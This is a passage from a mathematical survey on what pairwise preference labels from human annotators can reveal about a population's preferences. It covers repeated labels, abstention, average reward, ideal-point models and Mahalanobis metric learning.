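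$$\mu=\mathbb E[m(z)],\qquad \kappa=\operatorname{Var}[m(z)],\qquad \nu=\mathbb E[a(z)].$$

Here $\mu$ is the average preference on a scale from −1 to 1, $\kappa$ is the lasting disagreement between annotators, and $\nu$ is the share of answers with no preference behind them. An anonymous label is positive with probability $(1+\mu)/2$, so it carries information about $\mu$ only. The other two numbers can take any values that satisfy

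$$\nu\le1-|\mu|,\qquad \kappa\le1-\nu-\mu^2.$$

These limits exist because a type that has no preference with probability $a$ can have an average label of at most $1-a$ in either direction. So $m^2\le1-a$, and averaging over types gives the second limit. Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination within the limits belongs to some possible population. For an even split, three extreme cases are:

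| Population | $\kappa$ | $\nu$ | Two annotators disagree | One annotator gives different labels on a repeat | Abstentions, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is undecided and leans either way at random | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two fixed camps of equal size | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, and the interface forces an answer | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

An uneven split is just as ambiguous. If 70% of labels favour the first response, perhaps everyone chooses it 70% of the time, or 70% of people always choose it and the rest never do. Or perhaps 40% always choose it and the other 60% have no preference but are forced to answer, and half of their answers go to it. A developer would want to average out the noise in the first case, personalise in the second and ask a better question in the third.

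Anonymous labels on more items don't help identify the population distribution $G$ if the item parameters are free. For any $G$ and any discrimination, the expected share of positive labels falls continuously from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the threshold rises, so some threshold reproduces the observed share exactly. The analyst can choose a threshold separately for each item, so every $G$ fits every set of anonymous shares.

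### Repeats and abstention

Now let the same annotator label the item twice, with independent errors. Given the annotator's type, the expected product of the two labels is $m(z)^2$, so

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y^{(1)},Y^{(2)})=\mathbb E[m(z)^2]-\mu^2=\kappa.$$

Two annotators disagree with each other more often than one annotator disagrees with their own earlier label, and the gap is $\kappa/2$. In the table, the gap is 50 percentage points for the two camps and zero for the other populations. Repeated labels can't distinguish the undecided from those without a preference, but an option to abstain can, since the share of abstentions is $\nu$. Abstention alone can't distinguish the undecided from the two camps. Saravanan and colleagues prove that identifying all three numbers requires both kinds of data.

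The covariance formula fails if annotators remember their first answer and repeat it for consistency, because noise then looks like lasting disagreement. It also fails if people with no preference tend to pick the longer response instead of choosing as if by a fair coin, and forced labels then give the wrong $\mu$ as well. A habit of picking the response on the left does no harm if the interface randomises positions. The abstention result also assumes that nobody with a weak preference abstains to save effort. Even a correct $\kappa$ includes any stable difference between annotators, such as two ways of reading an ambiguous prompt, so it doesn't prove that they hold different values.

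Estimating $\kappa$ also takes many repeats. Its standard error is roughly $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ repeated pairs on an item, so measuring it to within 0.1 takes about 100 pairs. Saravanan and colleagues give a guarantee for choosing correctly between denoising, personalising and asking again. If $\kappa$ and $\nu$ are both at least 0.1 away from the cut-offs, a 95% guarantee for one item requires, in the worst case, about 15,000 repeated pairs, 61,000 single labels and 1,000 labels with abstention allowed. In their simulations, where the three cases were far apart, at most 64 repeats and 64 labels with abstention, on top of 512 single labels, were enough for each item. Almost no preference dataset has even that many labels on one item, so an analyst would have to pool $\kappa$ over many items.

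### Average reward

Anonymous labels identify the average preference, which weights each person's choices equally. Average reward also depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first response by 1 unit of log-odds, and 30% prefer the second by 4 units. The first response gets 52% of the labels, though its average reward is 0.5 lower than the second's. If everyone instead preferred the first response by 0.07 units, it would still get 52% of the labels, but its average reward would be higher than the second's.

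Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, with at least two responses and two types of user, no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels. They let each type have any reward function, and assume only that the same continuous curve turns reward differences into choice probabilities for every type. They also show that a very broad class of estimators can't consistently estimate the variance of reward differences across types without information about the annotators.

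Two labels from the same person make this variance estimable, at least approximately. Let $\Delta$ be a person's reward difference on an item, $\bar\Delta$ its population average and $F$ the logistic curve. Shirali and colleagues' formula is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\Delta)\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(F(\Delta))}{F'(\bar\Delta)^2}.$$

If everyone has a preference, the numerator is $\kappa/4$, the same quantity that repeats identify. The two labels can be on different items, because Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict the chance of any two labels from one person, then evaluate it as if both were on the same item. Nobody has to answer the same question twice, but the estimate depends on how well the model extrapolates. The formula also replaces the logistic curve with a straight line, which works poorly for polarised populations. For two equal camps with $\Delta=\pm3$, the true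 variance is 9, but the formula gives 3.3.

Knowing each annotator's type can replace repeated labels. If one person of every type labels an item, the odds that they all choose the first response rather than all choosing the second are $\exp(\sum_u\Delta_u)$, which depends only on the total reward difference. Shirali and colleagues use this to build a training loss that yields the policy with the highest average reward, apart from the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The loss discards every item on which the types disagree, and averaging across people matters most on those items. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss of this direct kind must discard them too.

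### What stronger assumptions buy

Some restrictions on the population make single labels much more informative. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, assume that individual rewards are distributed symmetrically around their average. The response most people choose then always has the higher average reward. The 70/30 example violates this assumption because its minority has stronger preferences. Even under symmetry, ordinary reward training can rank responses wrongly because it gives little weight to people with firm preferences. Aouad and colleagues instead train the model only to predict which response wins. In simulations that used personas based on real people and didn't impose symmetry, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%.

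Another option is to assume that rewards are linear in known features of the responses. The analyst can then lower the stakes. If the two responses in the 70/30 example were a quarter as far apart, everyone's reward difference would shrink to a quarter, and the first response would get only 47% of the labels. For small differences the logistic curve is nearly straight, so people count in proportion to how strongly they feel. Writing $x$ for the difference in features and $b$ for a person's tastes, the share who choose the first response is

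$$\mathbb E[F(b\cdot x)]=\frac12+\frac{\mathbb E[b\cdot x]}4-\frac{\mathbb E[(b\cdot x)^3]}{48}+\cdots$$

The series contains only odd powers, so the mean of $b$ appears in it but the variance does not. This is why linear models can avoid the impossibility result for average reward and still give no information about the spread.

Ge and colleagues prove a similar result for noise-free choices. They represent each voter as a unit vector, so all voters' preferences are equally strong, and let the analyst ask about any direction. One comparison per voter identifies the average direction but not the second moment. This is because any two voters with exactly opposite tastes give one vote to each response on every question. Replacing one such pair with another changes how tastes are spread, but not the average direction or any vote share.

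Two comparisons per voter are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. On a plane, suppose each voter answers two questions with almost the same direction. Only voters in a narrow arc of the circle say yes to the first and no to the second, so the share who give those answers is the share of voters in that arc. Varying the questions moves the arc around the circle. Ge and colleagues show that a single comparison is also enough if voters report whether their preference is strong.

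Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, keep one answer per person but offer three responses instead of two. In their example of the problem with binary choice, half the population has tastes $b$ and half has $-b$, so every pair of responses splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent. If people instead choose among three responses that one half scores at −2, 0 and 2 and the other half at 2, 0 and −2, the middle response gets 12% of the choices, compared with a third if everyone is indifferent. They use a theorem from econometrics to show that such choices identify the full distribution of tastes under the conditions listed in the table below. However, three options don't replace abstention, since undecided people and people with no preference would both choose each response a third of the time.

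A test of this used three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. When the training data changed from binary to three-way choices, the clustering method's accuracy in predicting the opposites' choices rose from 52% and 55% to 58%. For the third personality, it fell from 65% to 63%. A model that knew everyone's true type reached 71% to 77%, so the method's estimates were still far from good, even though identifiability held in principle.

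The opposite camps are a special case, though. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that if a population has exactly two types, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores, anonymous labels on every pair of at least five responses identify both sets of scores and the size of each type for almost all parameter values. Five is the minimum because there must be at least as many equations as unknowns. With $n$ responses, the two types have $2(n-1)$ free scores and one unknown share, and each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs gives one equation. Five responses therefore give 10 equations for 9 unknowns, while four give only 6 for 7. Two equal camps with opposite scores are one of the exceptions, and populations close to them will be very hard to estimate. The result also requires repeated comparisons among the same five responses, which don't happen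 when a language model writes new responses for every item.

Without such assumptions, anonymous labels can still limit the possible sizes of groups with different preferences. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) groups people by their favourite response and characterises the group sizes compatible with the pairwise shares. For example, if a response beats one rival with 70% of the votes and gets 40% against another, at most 40% of people can have it as their favourite.

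Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, add a different kind of label. They model the reward of each response as normal with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. Pairwise labels don't fix the origin of $r$ or the common scale of $r$ and $s$. So they add two anchor labels per response, which record whether its reward exceeds a low threshold $c_1$ and a high threshold $c_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the normal quantiles of the two shares, then

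$$s=\frac{c_2-c_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=c_1+sz_1.$$

With thresholds at 0 and 1, for instance, shares of 84% and 50% give $r=1$ and $s=1$. (These anchors are thresholds of quality, unlike an anchor set of items that everyone labels.) The spread $s$ still combines lasting disagreement with momentary noise, so we can't tell from it whether a population is undecided or divided. Fang and colleagues produce the anchor labels by calculating one score for each response, using a reward model or a language model as judge, and comparing it with both thresholds. Their method improved reward models on four datasets, but its anchor labels don't come from a sample of annotators, so they contain no disagreement between people.

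| Result | Labels | What they identify | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saravanan and colleagues | Single labels, repeats and abstentions | $\mu$, $\kappa$ and $\nu$ for each item | Fair coin when there is no preference; independent repeats; no model of rewards |
| Shirali and colleagues | Anonymous pairs | Not the ranking by average reward | At least two types with unrestricted rewards; one continuous choice curve |
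| Aouad and colleagues | Anonymous pairs | Ranking by average reward | Symmetric rewards; logistic choices |
| Ge and colleagues | One comparison, or two linked ones | Mean tastes from one; full distribution from two | Linear utility; known embeddings; tastes of equal length; questions in every direction |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | One choice among three | Full distribution of tastes | Linear rewards; known features that vary in every direction around zero; logit choices; tastes independent of the items shown; moments that don't grow too fast |
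| Zhang and colleagues | Anonymous pairs among five or more responses | Both types and their shares, with rare exceptions | Exactly two Bradley-Terry types |
| Fang and colleagues | Pairs plus two anchor labels per response | Mean and spread of each response's reward | Normal rewards, independent across responses; two fixed thresholds |

### Two different items per person

Most of these positive results need known features or recurring responses. The ideal-point model can do without both if the analyst knows which labels came from the same person and is willing to assume a population distribution. Suppose that ideal points lie on a line and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that each annotator labels two randomly assigned items. The algebra is simplest with standard normal errors $e_{ij}$, so that the label is positive when $\beta_ju_i-\alpha_j+e_{ij}>0$. Dividing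 by $\sqrt{1+\beta_j^2}$ turns this condition into

$$w_{ij}>t_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\beta_ju_i+e_{ij}}{\sqrt{1+\beta_j^2}},\qquad t_j=\frac{\alpha_j}{\sqrt{1+\beta_j^2}}.$$

Each $w_{ij}$ has a standard normal distribution, so the share of positive labels on item $j$ identifies $t_j$. For two items labelled by the same person, the errors are independent and only $u_i$ is shared, so the correlation between $w_{ij}$ and $w_{ik}$ is

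$$\rho_{jk}=\lambda_j\lambda_k,\qquad\lambda_j=\frac{\beta_j}{\sqrt{1+\beta_j^2}}.$$

The loading $\lambda_j$ is the item's discrimination, transformed to lie between −1 and 1. Once the analyst knows $t_j$ and $t_k$, the share of people who label both items positively identifies the correlation $\rho_{jk}$, because that share always rises with the correlation. Random assignment ensures that the people who labelled this pair represent the whole population. This guarantee would fail if people chose their own items, as raters on Community Notes do.

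One correlation is a single equation for two loadings. Three items rated together in all pairs, possibly by different people for each pair, give three equations for three loadings:

$$\lambda_1^2=\frac{\rho_{12}\,\rho_{13}}{\rho_{23}}.$$

For example, take three evenly balanced items with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The shares of people who label both items of a pair positively are 33.0% for items 1 and 2, 31.5% for items 1 and 3, and 29.8% for items 2 and 3. Unrelated labels would give 25%. These shares correspond to correlations of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, so $\lambda_1^2=0.64$. The first loading is therefore 0.8 or −0.8, and choosing its sign determines the other two loadings, which is the usual reflection ambiguity. The original parameters follow from $\beta_j=\lambda_j/\sqrt{1-\lambda_j^2}$ and $\alpha_j=t_j/\sqrt{1-\lambda_j^2}$.

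A chain of jointly rated items doesn't identify the loadings. If people rate items 1 and 2 together, and items 2 and 3, but nobody rates both 1 and 3, then loadings of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.375 produce the same two correlations as 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Adding a fourth item that people rate with item 1 and with item 3 adds equations but still doesn't identify the loadings, because the four correlations stay the same if the analyst multiplies $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_3$ by a constant and divides $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$ by it.

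To see the general rule, draw a graph with a node for each item and an edge between two items if enough people have rated both to reveal their correlation. Suppose all loadings are nonzero, and let $x_j$ be the change in $\log|\lambda_j|$ between two solutions with the same correlations. Every edge then requires

$$x_j+x_k=0.$$

The change reverses sign at each step along a path. Going around a cycle with an odd number of steps therefore gives $x_j=-x_j$, so the change must be zero. Without an odd cycle, the items fall into two groups with edges only between them, and the changes can alternate in sign without being zero. The data therefore determine all the loadings in a component of this co-rating graph, up to a common sign, if and only if the component contains an odd cycle. The assumed mean and variance put separate components on the same scale, but the signs of the loadings in each component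 can still be flipped independently.

If one person labels item $j$ twice, the correlation between the two labels is $\lambda_j^2$. This adds a loop from the item to itself, which is a cycle of length one. Asking some people to label one item twice is therefore enough to identify a whole chain. Conversely, a triangle of different items predicts what repeated labels would have shown, without relying on annotators to forget their first answers. In the example, annotators would give item 1 the same label again 72% of the time, so its lasting disagreement $\kappa$ is 0.44.

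In two dimensions, each correlation is the inner product of two loading vectors. Allowing for rotation, $m$ items have $2m-1$ unknown loadings, so by a count of equations and unknowns, the model needs at least five items, which give 10 correlations for 9 unknowns. Two labels per annotator can be enough only because the model treats annotators as draws from a population rather than fitting a free ideal point for each one. This also avoids the doubled threshold gaps of joint estimation.

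These results don't locate any individual, because the correlations come from pooling many people's pairs of labels, and each person still gives only one of four patterns. The population estimates also need a lot of people. If 100 annotators rate each pair in the example, the standard error of $\lambda_1^2$ is roughly 0.4, which is nearly useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. With 10,000 per pair, it is about 0.04.

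### A bell curve or two camps?

This derivation assumes a normal distribution, an assumption that two labels per person can barely test. The three shares in the example (33.0%, 31.5% and 29.8%) also fit a population split into two equally large camps. In one camp, each person labels items 1, 2 and 3 positively with probabilities of 83%, 74% and 70%. In the other, the probabilities are 17%, 26% and 30%.

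Having everyone label all three items wouldn't distinguish the two populations either. Both populations are symmetric and the items are evenly balanced, so once the probabilities for pairs of labels match, each of the eight patterns of three labels also has the same probability in both populations. With a fourth item, the predictions for the two populations would differ slightly, but detecting the difference would take a very large sample.

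The lasting disagreement on item 1 depends much less on whether we assume a bell curve (0.44) or two camps (0.43). With two or three labels per person, an analyst can therefore learn a fair amount about how strongly people differ on these items, but almost nothing about whether they form camps.

### What more labels per person add

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, study how well the distribution of preferences in a population can be estimated as the number of labels per person grows. Each person has an unknown probability $p_i$ of giving a positive label and gives $t$ independent labels, as if everyone answered one item $t$ times. The distribution of positive-label counts depends on the population only through its first $t$ moments, which are the averages of $p_i,p_i^2,\dots,p_i^t$. One label per person therefore identifies the mean of $p_i$, and a second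 label also identifies its variance.

Two labels per person are sometimes enough to determine the distribution of $p_i$. If a quarter of people give two positive labels, a quarter give two negative ones and half give one of each, the mean of $p_i$ is 0.5 and its variance is zero, so $p_i$ is 0.5 for everyone. A histogram of individual averages would wrongly put half the population at 0 or 1.

Usually, though, very different populations share their first few moments. Suppose that half of a population has a 0.25 probability of giving a particular label and the other half has a 0.75 probability. In another population, the probability is 0.5 for three quarters of people, 0 for one eighth and 1 for one eighth. Both populations have a mean of 0.5, a variance of 0.0625 and the same third moment, so even three labels per person can't distinguish them. With four labels per person, 32.0% of the first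 population and 34.4% of the second would give the same label every time. Detecting this difference reliably would take several thousand people.

Tian and colleagues estimate each moment from the counts, then search for a distribution with matching moments. They measure error as the average distance people would have to move along the scale from 0 to 1 to turn the estimate into the true distribution. Given enough people with $t$ labels each, their error is at most about $\pi/t$, while the histogram's error shrinks only like $1/\sqrt t$. In the worst case, no method can guarantee an error below $1/(4t)$. For two labels, this minimum is 0.125, and the upper bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the largest possible error. The number of people required also grows exponentially with $t$. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues,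 2019) shows that ordinary maximum likelihood achieves the same $1/t$ rate, as long as $t$ is below a constant times the logarithm of the number of people.

People rarely label the same item twice in preference data, so the labels reveal less. If each person labels $k$ different items once, the data show how often a person labels every item in a set of up to $k$ positively, but not the higher moments of people's probabilities of labeling a single item positively. Tian and colleagues extend their method to several probabilities per person, but the error still shrinks only as the number of labels for each probability grows.

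This is consistent with the result of Ge and colleagues, who need two labels per person to identify an entire distribution, because their analyst knows the features of every item and can choose any question. Variety in known items can make up for having few labels per person. On a line, with known item parameters, even one anonymous label per person would be enough. Suppose that items have a discrimination of 1 and thresholds that cover the whole line. The share of positive labels at each threshold is the share of people whose location plus noise is above it, so the shares give the distribution of location plus noise. The analyst knows the noise distribution and can therefore remove it, although the noise blurs fine detail. For instance, at a threshold of 1.5, two equal groups at −3 and +3 would give 41% positive labels, and a population entirely at 0 would give 18%.

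To learn the shape of a population's distribution from single labels, the analyst needs item parameters estimated without assuming that the population is normal. A model that makes this assumption chooses the thresholds so that a normal population reproduces the observed shares, and an analyst who uses those thresholds will get the same normal distribution back. One possible source of suitable parameters is a smaller panel of annotators who each label many of the items.

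## Learning a shared distance from a few comparisons per person

In the models so far, each item has its own unknown discrimination and threshold. An analyst who already knows the responses' coordinates has much less to estimate. Language models can supply these coordinates as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together.

However, the distance between two embeddings may not reflect how people compare the responses. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, give the example of a shopper who cares more about a shoe's price than its colour, and whose preferred material depends on the price. Ordinary distance gives every feature the same weight and doesn't let features interact. Xu and Davenport therefore use a Mahalanobis distance,

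$$\|z\|_M=\sqrt{z^\top Mz},$$

where $M$ is a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix that is positive definite, meaning that $z^\top Mz>0$ for every nonzero $z$. Its diagonal entries weight the features, and its other entries let them interact. Xu and Davenport learn $M$ together with one person's ideal point. In later work, many annotators share $M$ while each has their own ideal point.

### A measurement that is linear in the unknowns

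For an item with responses at $a_j$ and $b_j$, let $x_j=a_j-b_j$ be their difference and $c_j=(a_j+b_j)/2$ their midpoint. If all items have the same noise, the log-odds of choosing $a_j$ are

$$\psi_{ij}=\|u_i-b_j\|_M^2-\|u_i-a_j\|_M^2=2x_j^\top M(u_i-c_j).$$

This multiplies two unknowns, $M$ and $u_i$. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, remove the product by replacing the ideal point with a transformed one. With $w_i=2Mu_i$ (they use the opposite sign),

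$$\psi_{ij}=x_j\cdot w_i-2x_j^\top Mc_j,$$

which is linear in $w_i$ and $M$. In the terms used earlier, the discrimination is now the known vector $x_j$, and a single matrix determines all the thresholds. The coordinates also fix the origin and the axes, so no conventions of scale are needed. Once the analyst knows $M$ and $w_i$, the ideal point is $u_i=\frac12M^{-1}w_i$.

Because $M$ is symmetric, it has $D=d(d+1)/2$ unknown entries, and each of $n$ annotators adds $d$ more unknowns. If everyone labels $k$ items, identification therefore requires

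$$k\ge d+\frac Dn.$$

Canal and colleagues first analyse the case where the analyst observes $\psi_{ij}$ exactly. In the slides *Metric learning from lazy, opinionated crowds*, So (2024) calls such answers unrealistic but mathematically easy to work with. An analyst would learn these exact values if annotators could relabel their items without limit, so this is the right case for studying identification.

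Every annotator needs at least $d$ labels, because nobody else's labels contain information about $w_i$. The labels must also cover at least $D+d+1$ different responses. Canal and colleagues construct designs that meet these minimums exactly and identify $M$ and all the ideal points, for almost any placement of the responses. With as many annotators as dimensions, about $1.5d$ labels each are enough. With $D$ annotators, $d+1$ are enough:

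| Dimensions | Unknowns in $M$ | Labels needed from one person alone | Labels each, with $D$ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 55 | 65 | 11 |
| 512 | 131,328 | 131,840 | 513 |
| 4,096 | 8,390,656 | 8,394,752 | 4,097 |

These savings depend on people sharing one distance. Canal and colleagues tested this on the colour preferences of 48 people, who compared all pairs of 37 colours. Each colour had three coordinates: lightness, red versus green, and blue versus yellow. A learned common $M$ predicted held-out choices much better than ordinary distance, and it gave lightness by far the most weight. With fewer than 20 comparisons per person, the common $M$ predicted choices slightly better than a separate $M$ for each person. With many comparisons, separate matrices appeared to predict better, which suggests that people share a distance only approximately.

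### With $d$ comparisons or fewer, every distance fits

Most annotators give far fewer than $d$ labels, which is too few to locate them. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) prove in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that, if the responses are in general position, $M$ cannot be learned even by pooling a few labels from each of very many people.

Their version of general position requires the differences $x_j$ to be linearly independent in every set of at most $d$ comparisons that contains no cycle (such as A with B, B with C, and C with A). Almost every finite set of points meets this condition.

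Suppose it holds and each annotator gives at most $d$ labels. Then for every positive definite matrix $M'$, there are ideal points that make $M'$ produce exactly the same log-odds as the true $M$, even with infinitely many annotators.

To prove this, take one annotator. The matrix $M'$ fits their labels if some vector $w'_i$ satisfies

$$x_j\cdot w'_i=\psi_{ij}+2x_j^\top M'c_j$$

for every item $j$ they labelled. These are at most $d$ linear equations in $d$ unknowns. If the comparisons contain no cycle, the vectors $x_j$ are linearly independent, so a solution exists whatever the numbers on the right.

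If there is a cycle, one of its equations is redundant. Each term on the right is a difference between a score for $a_j$ and a score for $b_j$, since $2x_j^\top M'c_j=a_j^\top M'a_j-b_j^\top M'b_j$. The right-hand sides therefore sum to zero around the cycle, and so do the differences $x_j$ on the left. We can remove one equation from a cycle at a time until no cycles remain, then solve the remaining equations as before.

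The resulting ideal point is $u'_i=\frac12M'^{-1}w'_i$. Because $w'_i$ appears only in annotator $i$'s equations, the same argument works for each annotator separately, which completes the proof for any number of annotators.

For an example in two dimensions, let the true $M$ be the identity matrix and put an annotator at $(1,0)$. Item 1 offers a response at $(1,0)$ or one at $(0,0)$, and item 2 offers $(0,1)$ or $(0,0)$. The log-odds of choosing the first response are 1 and −1. Now take the wrong matrix

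$$M'=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two equations give $w'_1=1+4=5$ and $w'_2=-1+1=0$, so

$$u'=\frac12M'^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}5\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5/6\\-5/6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Someone at $(0.83,-0.83)$ who judges by the wrong distance has the same log-odds on both items as someone at $(1,0)$ who judges by the true distance.

A third comparison tells them apart. For $(1,1)$ against $(0,0)$, the true log-odds are 0, but $M'$ with its adjusted ideal point predicts −2. The third difference is the sum of the first two, so the annotator's location cancels in

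$$\psi_3-\psi_1-\psi_2=-2M_{12}.$$

This annotator's three labels therefore reveal one entry of $M$, and annotators who make other comparisons can supply the rest.

### Responses on a line or a plane

An annotator's labels provide information about $M$ only if the differences $x_j$ for that annotator are linearly dependent, so that some combination of the labels cancels $w_i$. This always happens with $d+1$ labels, but with fewer it requires a special arrangement, such as responses that lie on one line.

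Suppose the same annotator compares $(1,0)$ with $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$ with $(0,0)$. The second difference is twice the first, so

$$\psi_2-2\psi_1=-2M_{11}.$$

The log-odds are 1 and 0, which gives $M_{11}=1$. Two labels would be enough for this even in a thousand dimensions.

Wang and colleagues extend the idea to any $r$-dimensional subspace $V$ through the origin that contains enough different responses (three if $V$ is a line). If each annotator compares $r+1$ pairs within $V$, then $r(r+1)/2$ annotators are enough to identify distances within $V$. The annotators' ideal points don't have to lie in $V$, because each has a corresponding point in $V$ that gives the same log-odds for every pair of responses there.

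Different groups of annotators can cover different subspaces. If the columns of $B$ form an orthonormal basis of one such subspace $V$, the labels on $V$ identify the smaller matrix $B^\top MB$. The smaller matrices from all the subspaces together determine $M$ if and only if the matrices $zz^\top$, for all points $z$ in all the subspaces, span the space of symmetric matrices. Otherwise there is a nonzero symmetric matrix $A$ with $z^\top Az=0$ on every subspace, and adding a small multiple of $A$ to $M$ changes none of the smaller matrices.

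In two dimensions, lines through $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ identify $M_{11}$ and $M_{22}$ but not $M_{12}$. A third line, through $(1,1)$, identifies $M_{11}+2M_{12}+M_{22}$ and so determines $M_{12}$. In general, identifying $M$ takes at least $D$ lines or $D/3$ planes. If recipes lay in one subspace and computer code in another, labels within each would not identify the entries of $M$ that connect the two. Given $w_i$, those entries don't affect a choice between a recipe and a piece of code, because $z^\top Mz$ for each response depends only on the part of $M$ for its own subspace. They matter for responses that mix the two, such as a recipe with code in it, and for converting $w_i$ into an ideal point.

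The responses don't even have to share a subspace. Two comparisons with the same difference $x$ but different midpoints $c_1$ and $c_2$ give

$$\psi_1-\psi_2=2x^\top M(c_2-c_1).$$

A developer could try to create such pairs by making the same edit, such as adding an apology, to two responses. This would work only if the edit shifts both embeddings by the same amount.

### Binary labels

With binary labels, Wang and colleagues estimate each subspace's piece by maximum likelihood. They then find the matrix that best matches all the pieces and, if necessary, adjust it so that no squared distance is negative. With $N$ subspaces, the error in $M$ is, with probability $1-p$, at most a constant times

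$$\frac1\sigma\left(\gamma\sqrt N+\varepsilon d\sqrt{\log\frac{2d}p}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ bounds the error in each piece, $\gamma$ bounds its bias, and $\sigma$ is larger when the subspaces cover more directions. For randomly chosen subspaces, $\sigma$ grows roughly as $\sqrt N$, so adding subspaces averages out the random errors but not the bias.

The bias is a real concern when annotators give few labels. For $n$ annotators with $k$ labels each on one subspace, the bound on the squared error of its piece is of order

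$$\sqrt{\frac{r^2+nr}{kn}},$$

which approaches $\sqrt{r/k}$ as $n$ grows. More annotators alone therefore don't bring the bound to zero.

This is the incidental-parameters problem again. If each annotator labels two comparisons with the same difference $x$, the labels follow a Rasch model because the discriminations are equal. Unconstrained joint estimation then doubles every gap between thresholds, so its estimate of $M$ converges to $2M$. Doubling $M$ preserves the relative weights of the features, but with unequal differences the inflation could vary by direction. Conditional estimation avoids the problem when the differences are equal.

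Wang and colleagues tested their method on simulated labels. In ten dimensions, where at least 55 lines are necessary, they placed responses on 80 random lines. Two comparisons per annotator were enough to recover $M$ well, and more comparisons improved the result. In another experiment, 60 annotators per line gave four labels each, and the estimate of $M$ improved with more lines. With 80 lines, this design uses 19,200 labels from 4,800 people to estimate 55 numbers. The method also worked when the simulated annotators were less noisy than assumed.

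These results are encouraging but somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice. Wang and colleagues set the estimator's limits on the size of $M$ and of the ideal points using the true values, which a real analyst wouldn't know. They also didn't test the method on real embeddings or human labels.

### Restricting the ideal points

In a third experiment, the responses lay close to the lines but not exactly on them. The theorem then applies in its strict form, but the method recovered $M$ well when their distances from the lines were small. This is possible because the theorem allows ideal points to be anywhere.

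Moving the response at $(2,0)$ in the earlier example to $(2,0.01)$ shows how much this freedom matters. The matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere now fits both log-odds, but only if the annotator is at $(0.75,100)$ instead of $(1,0)$. Any reasonable limit on how extreme an annotator's position can be would rule out this fit.

An assumption about the population can restore even more information. Take a single dimension, one label per person, and a true $M$ of 1. An analyst who wrongly believes that $M=2$ can fit every label by moving each ideal point halfway towards the midpoint of that person's item:

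$$u'_i=\frac{u_i+c_i}2.$$

If everyone is really at 0, the analyst has to believe that people whose items were centred at 2 are at 1, and that people whose items were centred at −2 are at −1. Such a match between people's positions and their items would be very unlikely under random assignment.

Suppose, then, that assignment is random and $w_i$ has the population mean $\mu$. The average log-odds on item $j$ are

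$$x_j\cdot\mu-2x_j^\top Mc_j,$$

which contain only $D+d$ unknowns however many annotators there are. If the analyst could observe log-odds, one answer per person would therefore be enough to identify $M$. Botosaru and Powell (2026), in *Moments of Random Coefficients in Short Panels*, prove a more general result for linear models with real-valued outcomes. The means and covariances of people's coefficients can be identifiable even when no individual's coefficients are, provided that these moments don't vary with the regressors (here, the items shown). Their condition for second moments has the same form as the one for joining subspaces, as it requires that no nonzero quadratic form vanish on every set of directions that the data cover.

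Binary labels show only the share of people who choose each response, so the analyst also has to assume something about the shape of the population. If $w_i$ is normal with covariance $\Sigma$ and the errors are standard normal, the share is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{x_j\cdot\mu-2x_j^\top Mc_j}{\sqrt{1+x_j^\top\Sigma x_j}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Changing the length of $x_j$ while keeping its direction and midpoint separates the numerator from the spread, so anonymous labels on a sufficiently varied set of items identify $\mu$, $M$ and $\Sigma$. For a known distance, Tatli, Chen and Vinayak (2024), in *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries*, likewise aim to learn a population's distribution from one response per person.

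This approach requires annotators' ideal points to be unrelated to the items they label. If people write their own prompts, their ideal points may lie closer to their items. In the one-dimensional example, the true value could then be $M=2$, and an analyst who assumed random assignment would estimate $M=1$.

Another option is to assume that people care about only a few directions. If $M$ has rank $r$, annotators ignore the other $d-r$ directions, and each $w_i$ adds only $r$ unknowns. Canal and colleagues show that, once there are enough people, the number of labels needed per person for accurate prediction grows with $r$ instead of $d$. Their proof requires the number of people to grow like $d^2$, though they suspect that linear growth in $d$ is enough. Models that restrict people to a few types similarly reduce the unknowns per person.

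This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a full-rank $M'$ still fits the labels and the analyst rules it out by assumption. The analyst can reject the low-rank assumption if no low-rank matrix fits the labels. But if one does fit and nobody has given more than $d$ labels, full-rank matrices fit equally well, and the only reason to prefer the low-rank one is that it is simpler.

The low-rank approach can work even without coordinates if responses recur. *Preference Completion* (2015) models the scores that $n$ users give $m$ items as a rank-$r$ matrix and shows that, up to logarithmic factors, each user needs about $r(1+m/n)$ comparisons. But if a language model writes two new responses for every label, $k$ labels per person make $m/n = 2k$. Each person then needs about $r(1+2k)$ comparisons, which is always more than the $k$ they supply.

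### Thousands of dimensions

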